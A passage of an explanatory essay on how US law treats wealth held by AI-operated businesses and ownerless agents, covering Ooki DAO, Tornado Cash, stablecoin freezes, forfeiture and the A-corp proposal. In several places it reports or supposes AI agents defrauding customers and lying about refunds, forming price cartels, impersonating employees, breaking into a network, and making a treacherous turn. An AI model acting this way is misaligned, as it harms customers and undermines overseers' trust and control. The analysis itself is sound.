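The CFTC therefore won by default in June 2023, about eight and a half months after it sued. In the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), the judge accepted the CFTC's factual allegations as true and held that the DAO, as an association, was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. The DAO had offered leveraged trading outside a registered exchange, acted as an unregistered futures broker and failed to identify its customers. The penalty was $214,514 for each of the three violations, or $643,542 in total.

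The accompanying *Judgment* (2023) permanently banned the DAO from trading and required it to take down its website. It also required any US web host or domain registrar that learned of the order to do the same. The judge thought closing the website might be the only way to give the ban any effect.

CFTC (2023) called the result a "sweeping victory", but no public record seems to show that anyone has paid the $643,542 penalty. The judge anticipated this problem in 2022. Nobody claimed that individual token holders could control the treasury, so it was unclear whether the CFTC could make them pay a penalty from it. The founders' settlement was more practical because it applied to named individuals.

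Ooki DAO was also easier to sue than an AI agent with no owner would be. An association needs at least two persons, and nobody disputed that the token holders were persons. An AI agent is not a person, so even a thousand copies of it would not be an association. A court that thought someone must be responsible would probably look for whoever launched the agent or still had access to its server.

Most importantly, the CFTC had a case against Ooki DAO only because the DAO had broken the rules. The strangeness of the organisation would not have been grounds to sue.

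### Code that nobody can change

Tornado Cash posed a different problem, because the US government tried to block software that no group of people controlled. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits a fixed amount into a pool, keeps a secret code, and later uses the code to withdraw the same amount to a new address. Because many people deposit identical amounts, outsiders cannot easily tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit.

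The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put the mixer Tornado Cash on its sanctions list on 8 August 2022 and listed it again that November, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. North Korean hackers had used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money. The listing prohibited Americans from dealing with the mixer, including the smart contracts (programs stored on a blockchain) that ran its pools.

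Six users sued. The project had already made the pool contracts permanently unchangeable in 2020, according to Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024). More than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a "trusted setup ceremony" that removed everyone's ability to update or control the code, according to the appeal court in a passage quoted by the writer Molly White.

A district court in Texas sided with the Treasury. According to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, the court found that the contracts were property and that the DAO behind Tornado Cash had an interest in them because they earned it revenue. The court also compared the contracts to vending machines, which make a standing offer to anyone who puts in a coin.

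The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed this decision in November 2024. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Don Willett (2024) wrote that the sanctions statute lets the President freeze the assets of foreign actors who threaten national security. But that power covers only property, and the court held that property must be "capable of being owned", according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Nobody owned these contracts, because nobody could change them, remove them or exclude anyone from using them.

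The court rejected the vending-machine comparison for the same reason, because the contracts, unlike a vending machine, have no owner, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). The Treasury also argued that the contracts were a service, which the sanctions rules cover. The court called them a tool that people use in providing a service, according to Arnold & Porter's *Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Sanctioning Authority* (2024). The court added that the North Koreans could still withdraw their money despite the sanctions.

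The Treasury did not appeal. OFAC (2025) removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025 and unblocked its property. Venable notes that the Treasury presented the removal as discretionary rather than required by the court.

The people involved received much less protection than the code. Co-founder Roman Semenov stayed on the sanctions list. Neither the ruling nor the delisting directly affected the founders' criminal cases, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted co-founder Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on two more serious charges.

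An AI agent that nobody controls may not benefit from the ruling, because it would differ from the pool contracts. The contracts run on every computer that maintains the Ethereum blockchain, so no single company can switch them off, whereas an agent like Automaton runs on a particular server whose owner can unplug it. Such an agent can also rewrite its own code, and so could anyone with access to the server. Arnold & Porter point out that OFAC can still sanction smart contracts that someone can change.

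The ruling also concerned code rather than money. A dollar stablecoin in an agent's wallet can clearly be owned, though not by the agent. Only the holder of the wallet's private key can sign a transfer, so the agent can keep other people from spending the stablecoin, whereas nobody could exclude anyone from the Tornado Cash pools. A court could therefore accept the whole ruling and still treat the agent's savings as property.

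A bigger obstacle to sanctions would be that the statute covers only property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Ruiz and Larkspur are American, and an agent without an owner has no nationality. The Treasury would have to find a foreign person with an interest in the agent's money, and the President would have to declare an emergency that the sanctions address. A business that sells bookkeeping software is unlikely to meet these conditions.

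### Stablecoins with a freeze function

Most AI agents that hold their own money hold it in stablecoins, which are easier to freeze than Tornado Cash's pool contracts were to block. The company that issues a stablecoin usually keeps administrator keys to the contract that records each holder's balance. The contract checks every transfer against a list of blocked addresses. If the issuer adds an address to the list, the tokens there stay visible but cannot move. Some issuers can also destroy blocked tokens and create the same number at another address, which lets a government take possession of them.

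The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, will make this ability compulsory. An issuer may offer a payment stablecoin only if it has the technology to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze, destroy or prevent the transfer of its tokens, and will obey them. An order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency, identify the tokens or accounts with "reasonable particularity", and be open to review or appeal. Exchanges may offer a foreign issuer's tokens in the United States only if the issuer has the same ability. The act takes effect by 18 January 2027.

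The largest stablecoin issuers already freeze tokens regularly. By late 2025, Tether, which issues the most widely used stablecoin, said it had frozen more than $3 billion in total. Circle froze about $75,000 of its USDC at Tornado Cash addresses soon after OFAC listed them in 2022, even though nobody could stop the pools themselves from working.

A stablecoin issuer can freeze an address without knowing who controls it, so a stablecoin wallet is one of the few places where an official could stop an agent's money without first finding a human. The agent in the earlier example that saved $1.8 million in USDC could lose the use of all of it in a single transaction. If it had saved in bitcoin and held its own keys, no issuer could have frozen the money.

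The GENIUS Act requires stablecoin issuers to obey orders but creates no new grounds for an order. A court still needs a warrant application, a lawsuit or a forfeiture case, each of which requires a suspected offence or violation. Issuers can also freeze tokens under their own terms. The Constitution restricts governments rather than private companies, so an owner challenging such a freeze would have to rely mainly on the contract and ordinary private law. If officials had pressured the issuer into the freeze, the owner could argue that the government had acted through the company.

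No public report from 2025 or 2026 seems to describe a bank, issuer or court freezing money because an AI agent controlled it. The lack of reports is weak evidence about how willing they would be to do so, because agents have held so little money. Truth Terminal's holdings were larger, but people controlled its wallets.

### Money with no offence behind it

Civil forfeiture is the remedy that could take Larkspur's money. The government does not have to convict anyone, and the defendant is the property. But federal law allows forfeiture only for certain offences, and the government must show that the money is more likely than not connected to one of them. If it claims that someone used the property to commit the offence, it must prove a "substantial connection".

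Even an agent that breaks the law might put only a little of its owner's money at risk. Suppose Larkspur's agent keeps charging 400 customers for a year after they cancel, and tells them refunds are on the way. At $12.50 a month, it collects $60,000. If this is wire fraud, the government can try to take the $60,000 but generally not the rest of the $4.74 million, which came from honest sales. The fraud would cost Larkspur about 1.3 percent of its savings, plus any fines and damages.

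Mixing the money with honest income would not necessarily protect it. For a year after the offence, the government can take an equal sum from the same bank account without tracing the original dollars. It might be able to take more than $60,000 if it could prove money laundering, because it could then forfeit any property "involved in" the laundering. That would require evidence that Larkspur had used its honest money to disguise the rest.

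It is also uncertain whether the 400 charges would be an offence. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, and Ruiz had none because she knew nothing about the charges. The agent cannot commit a crime because it is not a legal person. A company can be guilty because of what its employees intend, but US courts have not settled whether it can be guilty because of what its software does.

If a court attributed the agent's intent to Larkspur, the same reasoning would weaken Larkspur's best defence. The law protects an "innocent owner" who did not know about the offence, or who learned of it and did everything reasonable to stop it. Ruiz did not know, but the account belongs to Larkspur, and the court would presumably attribute the agent's knowledge to the company as well. If the court attributed neither intent nor knowledge to Larkspur, there would be no offence, and Larkspur would not need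 the defence.

Some offences that agents have committed in tests would not lead to forfeiture. The government generally cannot take the proceeds of price fixing, which was common in Vending-Bench Arena, although price fixing can lead to heavy fines and lawsuits from customers.

The procedure also protects an owner who responds. A federal agency that seizes property generally has to send notice within 60 days. The owner then has at least 35 days to file a claim, and the government has another 90 days to go to court or return the property. If nobody files a claim, the agency can keep property worth up to $500,000 without going to court. Larkspur's agent would probably notice the letter before Ruiz did and could draft the claim, but a human would have to sign it under penalty of perjury. An owner who has stopped reading notices could lose $60,000 this way.

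If all the money was earned lawfully, the government has no wrongdoing to allege and cannot simply take the money. The Fifth Amendment bars it from depriving anyone of property without due process of law or taking private property for public use without just compensation. These protections cover companies as well as people. If the government took Larkspur's software for public use, it would have to pay the market value, so the company would be about as rich as before.

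The Eighth Amendment also prohibits excessive fines, which can limit forfeiture even when an offence has taken place. In the 2019 case Timbs v. Indiana, the Supreme Court ruled that states must obey this limit too. Indiana had tried to take a $42,000 car from a man whose drug offence carried a maximum fine of $10,000.

Congress could tax AI-operated businesses more heavily, require a human to approve their decisions, or make it an offence to run one without supervision. Larkspur would then have to comply or close, and it might forfeit money it earned by breaking the new law. But the Constitution bars retroactive criminal punishment, so the $4.74 million Larkspur had already earned would mostly be safe. A government that wants to limit such wealth therefore has to act before the businesses accumulate it.

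### Money with no owner

Larkspur has a person, Ruiz, who can defend its money. An agent running a wallet that has no owner and sits outside any company would have no such person, and it cannot file a claim itself. In a forfeiture case, the government would publish a notice online, wait for claims and, if none came, ask the court for a default judgment. It would still have to describe facts linking the money to an offence, but nobody would dispute them, just as nobody disputed the CFTC's allegations against Ooki DAO.

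The developer who launched the agent could claim to still own its money, and a cloud company could ask for unpaid rent. But claiming ownership would mean admitting a connection to the agent, which might make the claimant liable for what it had done. Ooki DAO's members faced the same choice and did not come forward. A developer might well do the same if the agent had $5,000 and a pending lawsuit, but come forward if it had $5 million and no lawsuit pending.

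One of Bayern's memberless LLCs would be in a stronger position. If a court accepted that the company still existed, it would own the money, and a lawyer on retainer could defend it. It could invoke the same constitutional protections as Larkspur, although no human would benefit from them. The government would probably argue that the company had dissolved when its last member left.

If an agent operated without a company, the state might not need to prove an offence to take its money. Under the doctrine of escheat, property that has no owner passes to the state, most often when someone dies without a will or heirs. In England, whatever a company still holds when it is dissolved generally goes to the Crown. These rules do not punish anyone, so it would not matter that the agent had earned its money honestly. An agent with no owner would therefore lack the legal protection that makes Ruiz's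 money so hard to take.

US states mostly apply this idea through unclaimed-property laws, which fit an agent badly. If an account's owner has not been in touch for a set period, often three to five years, the bank or exchange must hand the money to the state, which keeps it for the owner to claim. The laws are written for cases where an owner exists but is missing and a company holds the money. No company holds the money in an agent's own wallet, and the wallet may be in use every day.

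Under the common law, someone who finds abandoned property and takes possession of it can often keep it. If a developer deliberately abandoned an agent and its wallet, the first person to gain control of the wallet, possibly the owner of the server the agent ran on, might claim the contents. No US court seems to have decided whether such a finder or the state should get money that an AI agent earned.

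If the state won in court, it would still have to collect the money. If the agent held bitcoin, the state would need the private key, which might exist only in the memory of a running program. Switching off the server could destroy the key, and then no one could spend the bitcoin. If the agent held USDC, a court could order Circle to freeze the tokens and, if Circle's system allowed it, reissue them to the state.

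## What optimists and pessimists expect of lawful AI wealth

A government would struggle to take Larkspur's honestly earned $4.74 million. An optimist might answer that nobody needs to take it, because Larkspur pays its taxes and Congress could regulate the company at any time, but a pessimist would reply that Congress won't regulate it.

### The optimists' argument

The optimists' case has four premises:

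1. Lawful trade needs counterparties, records and accounts.
2. These make the resulting wealth visible to the authorities.
3. Governments can tax, limit or seize wealth that they can see.
4. An AI system with something to lose has a reason to keep the law.

If all four hold, AI-operated businesses could grow rich while people kept control of them.

Trade leaves records, but a business paid in stablecoins may not have to identify anyone until it spends the money on things like buildings or staff.

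Larkspur's tax and bank records do not show that an AI system runs it. The optimists' best reply is that a government could simply ask whether one does.

Governments can easily tax visible wealth, but they would need a new law to limit it, and they can usually seize it only if there has been an offence. Optimists can answer that legislatures have time to pass such laws before the fortunes become large, though legislators may not want to.

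Some people are optimistic because they doubt that AI will become so capable. Kolt cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) among the works that question whether it is feasible to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. If the doubters are right, agents will probably keep needing human help, and most AI-operated businesses will stay close to arrangement (a), with an owner in charge. The agents that failed to pay for their own computing fit this view, but the rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores fits it less well.

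### Giving AI systems something to lose

Writing on the fourth premise in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect the race to build AGI to produce systems with goals that humans do not share. Humans and AI systems would then have reason to fear each other, and the conflict could become violent. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, would give AI systems the basic rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which companies already have. Their argument is based on human safety and does not depend on whether AI systems have welfare.

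*Beyond Control*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the present situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to open conflict. Suppose that peace is worth 3 points to each side, open conflict is worth 1 to each, and a surprise attack is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim. Attacking then earns a side 5 instead of 3 if the other stays peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks.

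Suppose the two sides also trade, which gives each another 4 points while peace lasts. Peace is then worth 7, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein expect many small deals over a long period to have this effect, much as trade tends to promote peace between countries. But a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

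The threat of losing customers also restrains an AI system only if it gains a lot from trade. The Polish developer's agent earned $1.11 in a month, so it would have little to lose. Even large earnings might not restrain a highly capable AI system if it could take by force far more than humans could ever pay it.

*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes stronger rights. An AI system would own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing it needs to exist. These rights would be "unalienable", like a person's right to bodily integrity. This might reassure an AI system that feared deletion, but it would weaken the optimists' third premise, because a court could not take the computing as a penalty. The system's money could still be at risk.

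Supporters of AI rights disagree about how much control people should keep over AI systems. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that a person can switch an AI system off temporarily without permanently harming it, so safety measures may not conflict with its rights. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) would reconcile safety measures with AI rights by balancing rights against each other and requiring due process.

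### The A-corp

An AI system can split, copy itself and disappear, which makes it hard to penalise. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an agent that makes 17 copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection and consults several other companies' models. One of these programs connects to a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the programs no longer exist, and nobody can tell which one was responsible.

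To deal with the break-in, the law would have to link the AI system's act to a responsible human and tell one AI agent from another. Arbel and colleagues call the link "thin identity" and the boundary between agents "thick identity." They explain thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. If the police always punish Anna for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, Betty has no reason to stop. If each twin is equally happy when the other gets what she wants, punishing only one achieves little. A penalty therefore has to fall on all the programs that share the goal behind the act, and on no others.

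Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It would work like this:

1. A human forms the A-corp. A public register records the owner, the company's number and its public key, a code for checking its signatures. A sale of the company takes effect only once the register shows it.
2. The owner gives an AI manager the matching private key. Whoever holds this key can spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
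3. The manager issues weaker credentials, called tokens, to other programs. One program might be able to look at network settings but not change them, and another might be able to spend up to $100.
4. Banks and suppliers check each signature against the register before they deal with the company. If a program tries to exceed its limit, the check fails.
5. Every signed act counts as the company's own. The company cannot blame a rogue copy, and any damages come out of its assets.

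The company's property is meant to discipline its manager. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve any goal, so the manager has a strong reason to give broad powers only to programs that share its goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine one agent that wants to book a flight to Istanbul and a copy that wants to book one to Copenhagen. The first might let the second research taxis to the airport, and give it broader powers if it proved reliable.

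If the AI managing a company misjudges a helper and gives it full control, the helper can spend everything, and the manager cannot sue because the law does not recognise it as a separate party. Companies that make such mistakes run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving companies to behave like single agents with consistent goals. A fine on the company would then deter the programs that run it, even if nobody knew how many there were.

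Suppose Larkspur were an A-corp and its manager considered making the false charges to 400 former customers, which would bring in $60,000. If the company had a one in four chance of getting caught, refunds alone would not deter it, because it would usually keep the money. To deter the fraud, the total payment when caught would have to exceed $240,000. Larkspur could afford that, but a new A-corp with $100,000 could not. After the fraud it would have at most $160,000 to lose, so its average loss would be at most $40,000, less than the $60,000 it would gain.

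Wealth therefore makes the law a stronger deterrent, as the optimists say, but it also pays for good lawyers. If they cut Larkspur's chance of having to pay from one in four to one in ten, the payment would have to exceed $600,000 to deter it.

### Doubts about the A-corp

Kolt doubts that sanctions will reliably deter AI agents, because the agents' motives may differ greatly from those of people and companies. Developers may also be reluctant to build agents that can forfeit valuable business. Arbel and colleagues reply that a penalty can deter an agent as long as the agent changes its plans when they become less worthwhile, even if it does not fear the penalty. Their online simulation lets readers watch language models respond to different legal penalties, but it is modest evidence because they built it to support their own proposal. Claudius and Cash dropped the onion contract once someone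 mentioned the law, but they had little to gain from the deal.

The A-corp's owner could also undo the incentive by withdrawing all the profit, which would leave the manager little to protect. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an owner might pay the AI system a kind of salary by letting it use some of the company's money for its own goals. A salary of 5% of Larkspur's after-tax profit, for example, would be $47,400 a year. It is hard to predict how many owners would agree to this, or what the AI systems would buy.

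Competition among A-corps would favour companies that pursue their goals efficiently, whatever those goals are. If a cartel were profitable and hard to detect, as agents in Vending-Bench Arena found, companies that joined it would outlast those that refused.

An AI system might also behave well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave, which AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn. Arbel and colleagues answer that an AI system with a lawful way to accumulate assets gains less from breaking the rules. The other A-corps would want to protect the system they profit from, and the law could confiscate a misbehaving company's assets. But confiscation would come late, because courts would have no reason to act sooner against a company that had obeyed every law until its turn.

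The A-corp would produce better records than the US now has. An owner could not withdraw and leave the company with no human owner, as the founder does in Bayern's scenario. The A-corp's register would also name a person, not just a parent company as Delaware's AIC certificate would.

Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough people to register voluntarily. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car cannot check its credentials beforehand, and a dishonest agent may present false ones. Some customers want secrecy, and others prefer not to know. The proposal would therefore eventually require agents that deal with the public to act through A-corps, and businesses to check the agents' credentials. A business that failed to check could share liability for any resulting harm. A lighter version would cover only risky fields such as finance and health care.

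Under the full requirement, the register would show that software runs Larkspur and that Ruiz owns it. But she could still ignore the weekly reports, and Larkspur could still grow.

### The pessimists' argument

The pessimists' case also has four premises:

1. Each transaction is legal, and both sides want it.
2. Owners and governments profit when AI-operated businesses grow.
3. These businesses can use their profits to buy legal help and political influence.
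4. Control can therefore pass away from people without a breach that anyone must act on.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. About 60 percent of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent of GDP. A business has to please customers, who mostly earn their money by working, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

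If AI systems do most of the work, this dependence weakens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even careful owners feel pressure to delegate decisions to AI agents, because a firm whose managers check every decision loses business to a rival that lets its agents decide. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for human workers, while few comparable costs apply to AI systems. The argument does not assume that any AI system plots to seize power.

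The change could be hard to notice because people might be getting richer. Suppose people directly control 99 percent of an economy's income and AI-operated businesses control 1 percent. If the human part grows by 2 percent a year and the AI part by 20 percent, the two are equal after about 28 years, and the human part is about 75 percent larger than at the start. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme scenario, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities.

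The growth rates are the doubtful part of this example, since competition tends to reduce profits. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues also argue from history and incentives, and do not measure how much influence people have lost so far.

The earlier cases support some of the pessimists' premises better than others. Larkspur's customers are happy with what they buy, but real agents have behaved worse. Mona impersonated employees in emails to city officials, which is the kind of act authorities can investigate. A pessimist can reply that better agents may break fewer laws. The three models that Andon Labs tested in September formed no cartels, though none was honest with suppliers.

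Owners and governments profit from successful companies, and Delaware's budget already depends on them. But most of the real AI-operated businesses in the earlier cases made little money or lost it, so few people yet have a financial reason to defend them.

Optimists can also object that control has not passed to anyone else, because Ruiz can empty Larkspur's account whenever she likes. This objection is strong for one company with a living owner. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that oversight fails when AI systems make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to follow. Ruiz could take the money even if she couldn't run the company herself, and closing it would cost her $948,000 a year.

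### Buying help from the law

No AI-operated business in the earlier cases has lobbied a government, so the premise about influence rests mostly on what human companies do. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes.

AI-operated businesses would have other ways to benefit from the law. Kolt calls AI agents "consumers of law" when they use contracts and courts to get what they want. In Kolt's example of a start-up, one agent could buy market data and sue if the seller failed to deliver it. Another could license a patent and ask for a confidentiality agreement. An agent cannot sue in its own name, but it could hire a human to help, and several websites already let AI agents hire people. Larkspur would not need this workaround, since the company itself can sue.

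*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which Kolt co-wrote, says that private-law rights could help people and AI systems make promises that the other side can trust. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt warns that granting AI agents broad legal rights could backfire. Companies gained legal recognition and then used their power to shape the law, sometimes against the public interest, and AI agents might do the same.

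Agents may also help write the rules. Kolt notes that a Brazilian city used AI to draft a law in 2023 and that the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to draft regulations this way. An agent with that job might write lenient cryptocurrency rules that made its own transactions easier. Kolt also quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines an AI system given all the world's financial data and laws and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find loopholes that people would never notice.

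### Whether anyone would record the wealth

Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether anyone would record the wealth of AI-operated businesses, and about the separate question of whether anyone would want to act on that record.

Optimists have the better argument about records, at least for money in banks. A register of A-corps would fill the main gap in those records. Stablecoin wallets are harder to cover, but requiring sellers of computing power to check credentials would reach many of the agents that use these wallets.

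But governments have to want the records. A register of AI-operated businesses would face the same complaints about cost that helped end beneficial-ownership reporting for US companies, and owners who do not want competitors to know how their businesses work would oppose it.

### Whether anyone would act on it

Even a perfect register would not settle the disagreement about willingness to act. Arbel and colleagues argue that someone will earn the profits from automation in any case, quite possibly a few AI developers. If A-corps earned them, governments could tax the profits and give the money to people who had lost their jobs, or to everyone. A tax might also discourage AI systems less than it discourages people, who may respond by working less. People would still have the vote and could ban AI systems from critical industries.

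Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, because people who once paid for the government would depend on it. They compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments have less need to listen to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive but not decisive. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found oil.

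A government could be reluctant to limit AI-operated businesses because doing so would reduce its tax revenue. The table shows an imaginary country considering a limit that would halve these businesses' taxable profits.

| Annual tax revenue | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| From wages | $80 billion | $30 billion |
| From AI-operated businesses | $20 billion | $90 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | $120 billion |
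| Cost of the limit | $10 billion | $45 billion |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 10% | 38% |

By the later date, much of the $90 billion might pay for benefits to people who no longer earn wages. Those voters would lose income if the limit passed, so the redistribution that optimists recommend could lead them to oppose it. Optimists can answer that voters sometimes give up income for safety or independence, and that a visible danger would change many minds. The pessimists' scenario is difficult partly because a visible danger may never appear.

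Several US states have denied AI legal personhood, and Ohio is considering a ban on AI managers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) nevertheless expects some political recognition of AI personhood eventually, because law develops by analogy and companies already have rights. Such recognition matters less than it seems for a business like Larkspur, because US companies can already spend freely on independent political advertising, whoever or whatever makes their decisions.

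Measurement might help voters react earlier. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI systems' share of GDP, how much money they spend without supervision, and what fraction of major corporate decisions they make. A government could then set limits in advance. Arbel and colleagues mention licences that would tie an A-corp's permitted size to its record of trustworthy conduct. Unlike forfeiture, such a rule could restrain a company that had broken no law. It would burden the imaginary country least at the early date, but legislators would then be looking at businesses like Luna's shop, which is losing money, and might see no need for a limit.
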